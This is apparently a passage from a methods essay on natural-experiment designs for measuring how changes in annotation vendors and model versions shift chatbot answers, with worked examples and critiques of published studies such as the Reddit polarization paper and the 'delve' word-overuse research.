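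Suppose an old pinned version of the exposed chatbot went from 60 neutral answers to 61 over the same months. Using it as the comparison would give an estimate of 19 points, up from 15 using the rival. The extra 4 points might reflect something that both companies responded to, such as the White House's demand for "ideologically neutral" AI. A researcher with only the pinned version would attribute those 4 points to the new annotators.

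Pinned versions aren't always stable. In Scarso and colleagues' data, a numbered version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.3 through the API in the first round and 40.0 in late November, for unknown reasons. Using it as the comparison for Grok over those weeks would have added 23 points to the estimate. An open-weight model run on the researcher's own computer is a safer choice.

A rival's live model is exposed to the same news and political pressure as the chatbot being studied, but the event can also affect it more easily. The rival's developer may copy a popular change or train on the studied chatbot's answers, and the two companies may hire the same annotation vendor. Rivals also change for their own reasons. A study of Claude that used GPT-4o as its comparison in early October 2024, when OpenAI moved that label to a newer version, would have subtracted the change caused by OpenAI's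 update from the change in Claude. Using several rivals helps, as does leaving out any that released a new version during the study, as long as the researcher decides which to leave out without looking at the answers.

Answers on unrelated topics come from the exposed system itself, so they reflect any general change in its behaviour. If a new version declines more questions of every kind, subtracting the rise in refusals on medical questions from the rise on political ones leaves the part specific to politics. But annotators who reward hedging about politics may also teach a model to hedge about medicine, and the subtraction would then remove part of their influence.

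The comparison topic's score also needs room to rise or fall. Grok already gave the natural selection statement nearly 100, so that score could not have revealed a general rise in credulity. A disputed claim with a mid-range score would have been a more sensitive check. Researchers can also subtract both a rival's change and an unrelated topic's change, a design called triple differences.

### Checking the trends before the event

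Parallel trends concerns what would have happened without the event, so nobody can check it directly. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) calls the assumption untestable when the event reaches every exposed unit at once. Researchers can still check whether the systems moved together beforehand. An event-study plot does this by showing a separate estimate for each period:

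β_k = (E_k − C_k) − (E_−1 − C_−1)

Here k counts weeks from the event, and the last week before it serves as the reference. Here is how the vendor switch might look week by week:

| Week | Exposed chatbot | Rival | Gap | β_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 59 | 50 | 9 | −1 |
| −2 | 61 | 51 | 10 | 0 |
| −1 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0 (reference) |
| 0 | 72 | 52 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 78 | 54 | 24 | 14 |
| 2 | 80 | 55 | 25 | 15 |

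The estimates stay close to zero until the event, which makes the parallel trends assumption more believable. They then climb over three weeks, as they would if the company first gave the new model to only some of its users.

Egami and Yamauchi (2021), in *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Designs*, name two further benefits of several earlier periods. The extra data can make the estimate more precise, and they allow a more flexible assumption. For example, if the exposed chatbot had been gaining half a point a week on its rival, a researcher could assume that it would have kept doing so without the change. This amounts to fitting an interrupted time series to the gap between the two chatbots. The early November comparison for Grok has only one round before the change, so it has none of these benefits.

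A line that looks flat before the event can still contain a slow drift. A drift of half a point a week adds up to only 2 points over four weeks, which will probably go unnoticed if each weekly estimate has a standard error of 2 points. Over the next ten weeks, the same drift would add 5 points. Visible movement before the event may mean that the comparison is poor, or that the developer had already begun to adapt. If the change began before the reference week, every later estimate will be off by the amount of change that had already happened by then.

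### When companies change at different times

An event may reach several companies on different dates. Suppose developers A and B both move to the same new vendor, A in month 2 and B in month 3. The new annotators add 4 points to the share of neutral answers in the first month and 16 points by the second, and nothing else changes:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (switches in month 2) | 50 | 54 | 66 |
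| B (switches in month 3) | 50 | 50 | 54 |

For years, economists handled such data with a two-way fixed effects regression:

Y = system effect + month effect + β·D + error

D is 1 once a system has switched and 0 before. The three effects in the table are 4, 16 and 4 points, an average of 8. But the regression gives β = −2, as if the new vendor had made the chatbots less neutral.

The error comes from using A as a comparison after it has switched. Between months 1 and 2, A rises by 4 points while B does not change, which correctly gives an estimate of 4. Between months 2 and 3, B rises by 4 points, but A rises by 12 because its own effect is still growing. Subtracting A's rise from B's gives an estimate of −8. In this example the regression averages the two estimates, giving (4 − 8)/2 = −2.

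Goodman-Bacon's *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021) is one of the papers that showed this regression can count some real effects with a negative sign. Callaway and Sant'Anna's *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2021) offers a remedy, which is to compare each newly exposed group only with units the event has not yet reached, measure the change from the last period before exposure, and average the results with weights that are never negative. If a third developer, C, never switched and stayed at 50 throughout, this method would recover the effects of 4, 16 and 4 points. Without C, it could estimate only A's first-month effect, because no unexposed system would be left in month 3.

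Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to collect and re-estimate 1,430 results from 116 economics papers. Switching to an estimator like Callaway and Sant'Anna's reversed the sign in 14.9% of comparisons. The two estimates had opposite signs and differed by a statistically significant amount in only 3.9% of comparisons, so many of the reversals may be noise. Standard errors were also 40% larger on average with the newer method.

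AI studies may be more vulnerable than Hull's averages suggest. Effects can grow as a developer retrains on more of the new ratings, and because there are few large developers, all of them may eventually switch. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, show that the standard estimator gives an unbiased estimate of a particular weighted average effect if adoption dates are random. But companies choose when to change vendor, and one whose chatbot has embarrassed it may well switch first.

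### Building a comparison from several rivals

Sometimes no single rival moves in parallel with the exposed system, but a mixture of rivals does. Synthetic control chooses weights for the comparison systems so that their weighted average tracks the exposed system before the event. It then uses the same weights afterwards:

forecast for the exposed system in period t = w₁·C₁,t + w₂·C₂,t + …

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 (after the event) |
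|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed chatbot | 40 | 43 | 46 | 60 |
| Rival 1 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| Rival 2 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Half of each rival | 40 | 43 | 46 | 49 |

The mixture matches the exposed chatbot exactly in the first three months and gives an estimated effect of 60 − 49 = 11 points. Ordinary difference-in-differences, measured from month 3, gives 13 points with rival 1 and 9 with rival 2, because neither rival had been rising at the same rate as the exposed chatbot.

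Economists developed the method for cases such as German reunification, which happened to only one country. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, include it among the standard tools for such cases. But a good match before the event can be an accident. With ten rivals and three monthly readings, some mixture of rivals may fit almost perfectly without sharing any of the causes that drive the exposed system. Rivals' new releases can also make the weights unreliable, since a model that tracked the exposed system in spring may behave quite differently after a June update.

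### One company is one observation

A researcher might send 10,000 prompts to the exposed chatbot and report a tiny standard error. That error measures how precisely the prompts capture the chatbot's behaviour on those dates. It doesn't account for the chance that the chatbot would have shifted anyway. Because such a shift would affect the answers to all the prompts, the chatbot counts as one exposed unit for this purpose, however many prompts it answers.

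Alvarez and colleagues give the variance of a simple comparison between exposed and unexposed units as

variance = σ₁²/N₁ + σ₀²/N₀

N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of exposed and comparison units, and σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical sizes of their unexplained changes. Suppose companies' neutrality rates usually shift by about 4 points over a few months for unrelated reasons. With one exposed company and nine comparison companies, the standard error is √(16/1 + 16/9), or about 4.2 points, even if the researcher measures every rate perfectly. The researcher could still distinguish an estimate of 15 points from these ordinary shifts, but not an estimate of 5.

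Standard software can't estimate σ₁ from one exposed unit. The fitted equation passes exactly through that unit, so the software treats the unit's behaviour as if it contained no noise. Alvarez and colleagues simulated one exposed unit, 100 comparison units and no real effect. A test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so 84% of the time. With five exposed units, the rate was still 15%. They advise against reporting standard errors clustered by unit, the usual remedy for repeated measurements, when only one unit is exposed.

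A permutation test instead uses information from the comparison systems. The researcher treats each system in turn as the exposed one, estimates its "effect" against the rest, and ranks the real estimate among the results. The p-value is the share of all systems with an estimate at least as large as the real one. With one exposed system and nine comparison systems, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/10, however large the exposed system's jump. Reaching 1/20 takes 19 comparison systems, and going below it takes 20, the minimum that Alvarez and colleagues give for a test at the 5% level.

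Few AI studies could find 20 independent companies. Scarso and colleagues tested more than 25 model versions from only four companies, so a permutation test across companies could not produce a p-value below 1/4. Counting every version separately would produce a smaller p-value, but versions from one company are not independent because they share staff, policies and training data.

The test also assumes that the exposed system is no more erratic than the others. Web Grok's scores had a standard deviation of 30.6 in the first round, while several other models in the study returned the same number every time. A large jump is therefore less surprising in Web Grok than in those models.

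Researchers with few comparison systems but a long record can check whether the jump at the event is larger than the jumps on dates when nothing relevant happened. This requires many periods before the event and errors that behave in much the same way throughout.

### What false dates revealed in a Reddit study

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and tests false dates. It uses 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on Reddit's largest politics forum. It measures people's writing rather than an AI system's answers, but it uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing the exposed period, September 2022 to March 2023, with the same months a year earlier.

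The team scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by matching its phrases to speeches in Congress. Relative to the previous year, liberal-leaning authors' comments became more liberal after the release and conservative-leaning authors' comments became more conservative. The team then repeated the analysis as a placebo test with three false dates:

| Date used | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
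|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | −0.0030 | +0.0026 |
| One year earlier | +0.0033 | −0.0030 |
| Six months earlier | +0.0036 | −0.0020 |
| Midterm elections, 8 November 2022 | −0.0009 | −0.0004 |

All six false estimates are statistically significant, but Wang and colleagues focus on the direction of the estimates. Both groups moved towards the centre on the two earlier dates, so the team concludes that polarization was not already rising and that neither a general trend nor the midterms explains the main result.

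That reading answers one objection but leaves a more serious one. A false date should give an estimate near zero, but two of the three false dates produced a larger effect for liberal-leaning authors than the real date did, in the opposite direction. Differences of this size evidently arise without ChatGPT. The standard errors of about 0.0001 don't reflect this because they measure variation among authors, while the design compares one exposed year with one other year.

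The main table also shows that almost the entire estimate comes from a movement towards the centre in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In that comparison year, liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0029 towards the conservative end after 30 November, and conservative-leaning authors moved 0.0029 the other way. In the year of ChatGPT's release, the two groups moved by only about −0.0001 and −0.0003. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the earlier year's pattern rather than an absolute divergence.

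How the team sorted commenters may explain the movement in 2021. They labelled people liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by their comments from 1 June to 1 December 2021, a window that includes the comparison year's "before" months. They would label someone who happened to use a few Democratic phrases that autumn as liberal-leaning, and that person's later comments would tend to look more neutral even if their views hadn't changed. The comparison year would then show a drift to the centre just after the window closed, and subtracting that drift would make it look as if people had polarized in 2022.

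Several other results fit this explanation. The estimate for liberal-leaning authors is almost four times as large among infrequent commenters, whose labels depend on fewer comments and so more on chance. Wang and colleagues instead attribute this to infrequent commenters being more likely to use ChatGPT. In the test six months earlier, the matching date in the comparison year is 30 May 2021, two days before the sorting window opened. Authors in that year became more partisan just afterwards.

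The explanation would also account for the event-study plot, which shows little change before ChatGPT's release and a sudden shift right after it. The comparison year's "before" months all fall within the window used to sort authors, so any distortion would stay roughly constant until the window closed, one day after the date that stands in for the release. Sorting authors by comments from before June 2021 would remove this overlap and show how much of the estimate remains.

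## Changes of annotation vendor

A change of annotation vendor is the possible natural experiment that bears most directly on whether annotators shape a chatbot's answers, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how a real switch changed a model's outputs. The available evidence consists of training experiments, which show what effect annotators could have on a model, and news reports of when some annotators stopped working.

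### What changes with the vendor

Two vendors may employ very different people. Scale AI at first relied on many contractors to label text and images, and later recruited better-paid workers with doctorates or nursing degrees (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Mercor, a newer company, recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

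Vendors also differ in pay and working conditions. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes Sama, an outsourcing firm that employed annotators on shifts in Nairobi, and Outlier, a Scale platform that pays independent contractors by the task. Payment by the task gives annotators a reason to hurry, and a hurried annotator may judge an answer by its length or vocabulary instead of checking whether it is right.

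A change of vendor may change the annotation guidelines as well as the annotators. A Sama worker told Arends that her team did everything in Meta's own software apart from time tracking. With that arrangement, Meta could probably keep its guidelines when it changed vendor, so the switch would mainly change the annotators. If the vendor writes its own instructions, the switch changes those too, and researchers need more data to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the annotators' preferences. The vendor may also have its own quality checks, which determine whose ratings reach the developer.

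### Why the effect waits for a release

New ratings can't affect users until the developer releases a model trained on them, which may happen months after the contract changed. The intervention date in an interrupted time series is therefore the date of the first such release. The new annotators can't have caused a jump between the contract change and that release, so the interval is well suited to a placebo test.

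The first release may also show only part of the effect, because developers can go on using old ratings. A rough formula for what to expect is

expected change = share of annotation replaced × difference between the workforces × weight of annotation in training

The share is the fraction of training ratings that come from the new workforce. The difference is how far apart the answers would be if one copy of the model learned only from the old workforce and another only from the new one. The weight is how much of that difference remains in the product alongside other influences, such as written demonstrations and filters.

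Suppose a developer collects the same number of ratings every month and trains each model on the latest 12 months of ratings. It changes vendor on 1 March and trains a new model at the start of June, when 3 of the 12 months of ratings come from the new vendor. If the two workforces differ by 12 points and the weight is 0.5, the expected change is 0.25 × 12 × 0.5 = 1.5 points. A model trained the following March would use only the new vendor's ratings and should show a change of 6 points, but by then the developer will have changed many other things.

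The formula is a planning aid and can be badly wrong. If the developer keeps only the majority verdict on each answer, replacing a few raters may change hardly any labels, while replacing a few more may change many. The weight can also exceed 1. If raters pick the hedged answer 55% of the time, the reward model learns to score hedging only 0.2 points higher. But reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the higher score, so unless something restrains it, the model may hedge much more than 55% of the time.

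### How much difference annotators can make

Ali and colleagues, who trained copies of the same models on contrasting groups' ratings, provide a figure for the difference between workforces under controlled conditions. Each participant rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. After training, the team had GPT-4o mini score the copies' answers and pooled the results across seven models:

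| Groups whose ratings the team compared | Quality scored | Pooled difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

Conservative participants rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, so conservatives' ratings may have changed the models less. The first difference, about 5 percentage points, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that liberals care more about emotional awareness.

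The effects also appeared only in the quality the raters had scored. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on emotional awareness. A researcher studying a vendor switch should therefore measure something the annotators are likely to have judged. The result mildly supports designs that use unrelated topics as the comparison, although Ali and colleagues tested other qualities rather than other topics.

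In this experiment, one group supplied all the ratings and no further training followed, so the share and the weight were both close to 1. A commercial switch would usually have a much weaker effect. If 70% of the old vendor's annotators are liberal and 30% conservative, while the new vendor's are evenly split, the workforces differ by about a fifth of 4.9 points, or 1 point. With a quarter of the ratings replaced and a weight of 0.5, the expected change is about 0.12 points. A record of 100 prompts with 20 repeats each has a standard error of about 1 point, which is too large for this change to be detected. Differences in expertise or pay might have larger effects than politics, but the experiment did not cover them.

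A vendor's procedures can affect a model as much as its raters do. Compared with copies that had no extra training, models trained on five-point ratings were less toxic by 0.242 and those trained on two-way ratings by 0.198. That gap of 0.044 is larger than the gap between women's and men's ratings. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed shrank the reduction to 0.039. This rule discarded roughly 85% of the answers, and having less data may explain much of the smaller reduction. Even so, a new vendor with a strict rule about agreement could change a chatbot more through that rule than through its new staff.

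Another common-sense check is to drop annotators who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, which questions whether ratings express settled views at all. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half.

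A vendor that screens for consistency might therefore deliver stricter labels than one that doesn't, even if both recruit from the same population. Demographic data would not predict this difference, because annotators' backgrounds explained almost none of the inconsistency.

The 18.6% figure applies to labels. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered labels, so we don't know how many of a chatbot's answers would change. The link between consistency and strictness may also be partly arithmetical. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to give two similar prompts very different scores, so a consistency filter will tend to keep strict raters.

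### Four events as experiments

At least four changes since 2024 might serve as events:

| Event | Timing | Reported cause | Developers named | What outsiders would still need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotasks leaves Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan | March 2024 | No specific reason given to Kenyan workers | None | Which developers used these workers, and who replaced them |
| Customers leave Scale AI | From June 2025, but earlier for OpenAI | Meta's stake in Scale; for OpenAI, a need for more specialised data | OpenAI, and reportedly Google, Microsoft and xAI | Dates and shares for each customer |
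| Meta pauses work with Mercor | By early April 2026 | A security breach | Meta | Which work stopped, and which models it fed |
| Meta ends its contract with Sama | February to April 2026 | A newspaper exposé, according to workers | Meta | Which models the work fed, and who took it over |

**Remotasks**, a Scale subsidiary that gave people small annotation jobs online, told Kenyan workers by email that it was ending operations there from 8 March 2024, as Musau (2024) reported in *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*. Jon Gold, a journalist relaying an investigation by the news site Rest of World, writes that it also cut off Nigeria and Pakistan that month. The email gave no specific reason, according to Wanga (2024) in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*, so we can't judge whether the cause was related to the quality or content of the ratings.

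The exact date is also less helpful than it looks, because some workers may have stopped working or taken less care well before March. Mophat Okinyi, a former Remotasks worker, interviewed others for *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024). Their trouble began in December 2023, when the company that handled their pay started investigating money earned through Remotasks and they could not withdraw it.

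Kenyan workers' judgements may also have continued to reach Scale afterwards. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which owners of American or European accounts pay people in other countries, usually in the Global South, a share of the wage to do the work. Because neither the customers nor the replacement workers have been publicly identified, outsiders cannot fill in any term of the exposure formula.

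**Scale AI.** In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake and hired Scale's chief executive. Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to leave, and Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). Google's departure could be a fairly good natural experiment, because its apparent motive was that a rival now owned almost half of its vendor, which has little to do with how Google's models answered questions. But the reports describe plans, and a study would need the date on which Google first released a model trained on the replacement ratings.

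OpenAI's exit is a much weaker natural experiment. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said just after the deal that the company would keep working with Scale. Within days a spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI was phasing out the work and had begun before Meta invested. A researcher who dated the switch to June 2025 would therefore count some months as "before" when it was already under way. Scale also supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. If that fraction was 5%, then on Ali and colleagues' figures and with a weight of 1, even replacing an all-liberal workforce with an all-conservative one should move the emotional awareness score by about a quarter of a point at most.

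OpenAI's spokesperson said the company left because it needed more expertise than Scale could offer. At the time, OpenAI was turning to models that reason and carry out tasks. A company with new aims like these will change much more than its vendor, which also makes the effect of the switch hard to isolate. Meta can't serve as the comparison for any of these customers, because its ties to Scale grew closer at the same time.

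The 2026 breach at Mercor is closer to an outside cause. Attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that many companies use, and Mercor confirmed that the attack had affected it, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, as a company spokesman confirmed to Bindley (2026) of the Wall Street Journal.

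The attack on LiteLLM presumably had nothing to do with how Meta's chatbot answered questions. After a breach like this, there is less reason to suspect that the answers were about to change anyway than when a developer drops a vendor because it wants different data. Such a developer may be trying to change the answers in several ways at once.

However, only the timing of the breach was outside the developers' control. Meta chose to pause, while OpenAI kept its Mercor projects going as it investigated, according to the financial news site Benzinga. Perhaps Meta needed the data less, or had already planned to spend less on it. To avoid relying on that choice, researchers could compare all the developers that used Mercor before the breach with all those that didn't, whatever they did next. Customers who carried on would dilute the estimate. The comparison group would also include few large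 developers, because Mercor's customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

OpenAI could instead be the comparison for Meta, since it kept using Mercor when Meta paused its work with the vendor. This would require parallel trends and no change in Mercor's service to OpenAI, but at least seven class-action lawsuits over the exposure of contractors' data might have driven some annotators away. The breach could also affect models in ways unrelated to the ratings. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that it may have exposed developers' training methods. Developers might then have revised those methods, or rivals might have copied them.

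Finally, a pause is not quite the same as a switch. If Meta trained its next model on fewer expert ratings and did not replace them, any change in the model would show the effect of having less of this data, not whose preferences had mattered.

Sama announced on 16 April 2026 that it was making more than 1,000 people in Nairobi redundant after Meta gave notice that it was ending its work with Sama. One of them, whom Arends calls Grace, said staff had heard that the reason was a February exposé in the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet about intimate recordings made by Meta's smart glasses. Neither company answered Arends's request for comment.

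If Grace is right, the cause was outside Meta's plans for its annotators, but it was not independent of every output, because a company facing a privacy scandal may also change how its glasses respond to images of people. Researchers would do better to study an output with little connection to the scandal, such as how accurately the glasses identify objects.

The date the work stopped is uncertain too. Grace said Meta emptied the annotators' work queues on the night the exposé appeared, about two months before the redundancies. She was still working night shifts in April, so some work may have come back in between. Meta also paused its work with Mercor only about two weeks before Sama's announcement. If one of Meta's later models answered differently, an outsider would struggle to tell which loss caused the change. The kind of task affected might help, since Sama's staff worked on the glasses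 among other systems, while Mercor specialises in professional experts.

### The word "delve" as a test case

Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" so often that the word spread into scientific writing. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) found that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words between 2020 and 2024 in the abstracts of PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The journalist Alex Hern suggested that the habit came from annotators in Africa, where the word might be more common in everyday English. On this account, Nigerian or Kenyan annotators gave higher ratings to answers that sounded natural to them, and ChatGPT learned the word from those ratings.

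That would be a clear case of mediated influence, and Remotasks' exit seems to offer a natural test of it. Many African annotators lost access in March 2024, and the use of "delve" in scientific papers began to decline in April.

The first part of the story lacks support. Juzek and Ward searched collections of text from national varieties of English and found no sign that "delve" and 20 similar words were especially common in any of them. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because most of the collections contain only about a million words. "Delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words in PubMed abstracts in 2020. At that rate, a million words would probably contain it once or not at all, so the search could miss even a doubling in Nigerian English.

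There is somewhat better evidence that the later stages of training are involved. Meta has released its Llama 2 model both as a base version, trained only to predict text, and as a chat version that also learned from demonstrations and ratings. Juzek and Ward gave both versions 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's abstracts for the same papers, then measured how hard each version found them to predict:

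| Difficulty of prediction (entropy per word) | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT's abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |
| Difference | 0.017 | −0.165 |

The base version predicted the two kinds of text about equally well, but the chat version predicted ChatGPT's prose much better than the other text. Something in the extra training evidently caused this difference. It could have been the demonstrations, though, and the measure covers all features of the prose, not just a few frequently used words.

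To test raters directly, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the suspect words. Participants had no significant preference overall, but when an abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, they preferred the version without it, possibly because they had learned to associate the word with AI. India was a reasonable choice for imitating outsourced annotation in general, but the result is weak evidence about African annotators.

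*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 completed the same abstracts. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base version. Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people from the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, to choose between abstracts with many and few of the words that the tuned version favoured. Participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

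Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant preference, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each participant gave about 19 of them. They also fitted a model that accounts for these repeated ratings. It estimates the average at 0.524, with a standard error of about 0.016 implied by the reported z value. That z value tests whether the average differs from 0, but the relevant benchmark is 0.5, an even split. The average is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, so chance could plausibly explain the difference.

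Even a firm preference would leave the African hypothesis open. The experiment had no group from Britain or the United States, who might like the same words just as much. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they can't separate location or dialect from age, or from the task itself, since people who skim unfamiliar text may treat impressive words as a sign of quality. Working conditions also differed, with participants earning about $15 an hour and Grace at Sama earning about $230 a month before tax. The team removed every text that contained "delve" because the word was already notorious, so the experiment didn't test what raters thought of it.

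Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million preprints. "Delve" peaked in the first three months of 2024 and fell from April, soon after researchers had published lists of words that ChatGPT overused. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which attracts less suspicion, kept rising. Geng and Trotta infer that writers had begun to avoid words known to be typical of ChatGPT. They reject the explanation that OpenAI's GPT-4o caused the fall, because that model came out only in May.

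The models themselves changed later. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) asked models released between late 2022 and December 2025 to rewrite 2,000 abstracts that predate ChatGPT. They found that the newer models had stopped using "delve" and "intricate". The oldest OpenAI model they tested is GPT-3.5 and the next is GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, so the comparison can't show when in that gap OpenAI's models might have begun to change.

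Put in order, the events of those months leave Remotasks' exit with a great deal of competition:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Remotasks workers in Kenya begin to have trouble with their pay |
| 8 March 2024 | Remotasks ends operations in Kenya |
| March and April 2024 | Researchers publish lists of words that ChatGPT overuses |
| 8 April 2024 | OpenAI acknowledges the overuse in a social media post |
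| April 2024 | "Delve" begins to fall in preprint abstracts |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 18 July 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o mini |

The exit is very unlikely to have caused the fall in April. Within a few weeks, a developer would have had to collect ratings from other people, train a model on them and release it, and scientists would have had to use it to write and submit papers. Abstracts also reflect what scientists chose to keep, so they are a poor substitute for the model's own answers.

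The exit could have contributed to the later change in the models, but so could the publicity. Once OpenAI knew about the problem, it could have trained its models to avoid the word. Annotators anywhere could have started marking the word down, as the participants in India did, without any change of vendor. Each new model also had new training data and methods, any of which might have altered its vocabulary.

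A difference-in-differences comparison could help in principle. If "delve" disappeared sooner from the models of developers that had relied on Remotasks' African workers than from other developers' models, the publicity alone would not explain the gap. But nobody outside the companies knows which developers relied on those workers. Scale's customers included Google, Meta and OpenAI, but Remotasks also offered copywriting and image labelling, so a given customer may never have had its chatbot's answers rated in Kenya. Sama kept employing annotators in Nairobi for two more years. Arends cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling, any of which might have supplied African ratings to a developer that outsiders had placed in the comparison group.

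A developer could check its own records to see whether annotators in Kenya or Nigeria chose answers containing "delve" more often than other annotators who saw the same answers. Outsiders could run a similar experiment with raters in Africa, Britain and the United States, but most of those raters would by now have had a chance to hear about the word's reputation.

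## New model versions

Outsiders can usually find out when a developer released a model, but seldom when it changed its annotators. This makes release dates easier to use as the event in a natural experiment. However, a release also includes everything else the developer has changed since the last version, including training text, written demonstrations, reward models and often the system prompt, so the annotators' effect is hard to isolate.

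OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff test many minor adjustments to ChatGPT's training separately, then combine them in one updated model. If the share of neutral answers rises by 20 points on the day of such a release, a good comparison system can show that the release caused the rise but not which adjustment did, so new annotators might account for all 20 points or none.

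### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

In the best-known comparison of two model versions, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 1,506 questions from opinion polls, GPT-4 gave an answer 97.6% of the time in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 still answered almost every question, but 27% of its opinions changed. To check how much of this change was noise, the researchers ran each GPT-3.5 version twice. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the change was real.

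Some of the fall in GPT-4's answers to opinion questions may reflect worse instruction-following rather than OpenAI trying to make the chatbot more neutral. The opinion prompts told the model to pick the best single option, and the June version was worse than the March version at following instructions about the form of its answers. When the researchers asked for an answer in a set format, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. Both could have changed in the same release, so comparing the two versions can't separate these explanations.

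Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. The paper's first version tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". The apparent collapse was therefore largely a change of guess. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers and still found a fall in accuracy, from 84.0% to 51.1%. That doesn't quite settle the matter, because a rule that calls a number composite only when it ends in an even digit or a 5 would also score about 84% on such a test.

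The paper's programming test illustrates the objection better. The share of GPT-4's programs that worked as delivered fell from 52% to 10% because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once the team removed the marks, 70% of the June version's programs worked.

The objection does not undermine the opinion result, because studies of influence are usually about behaviour, and a chatbot that could take sides but no longer does has changed its behaviour. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that slightly different prompts could bring the old capability back. A researcher who uses only one phrasing of each question may therefore be measuring how the new version reacts to that phrasing.

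### When the AI judge changes too

Researchers often use one AI model to score another's answers, and the scoring model also gets new versions. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how these new versions affect the scores. Twelve models marked 977 Portuguese-language student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, although the evidence for that order comes mostly from Sunkavalli's own records.

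The panel allowed five comparisons between an older and a newer model:

| Version change | Shift in average score | Change in agreement with human scores (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
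| Meta Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

The agreement statistic is a form of kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. All five shifts in severity were larger than chance would explain. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next, and its agreement with human markers rose and then fell. Anthropic is the only company here with more than one comparison, so the evidence that a company's updates don't consistently shift severity in one direction comes only from its models.

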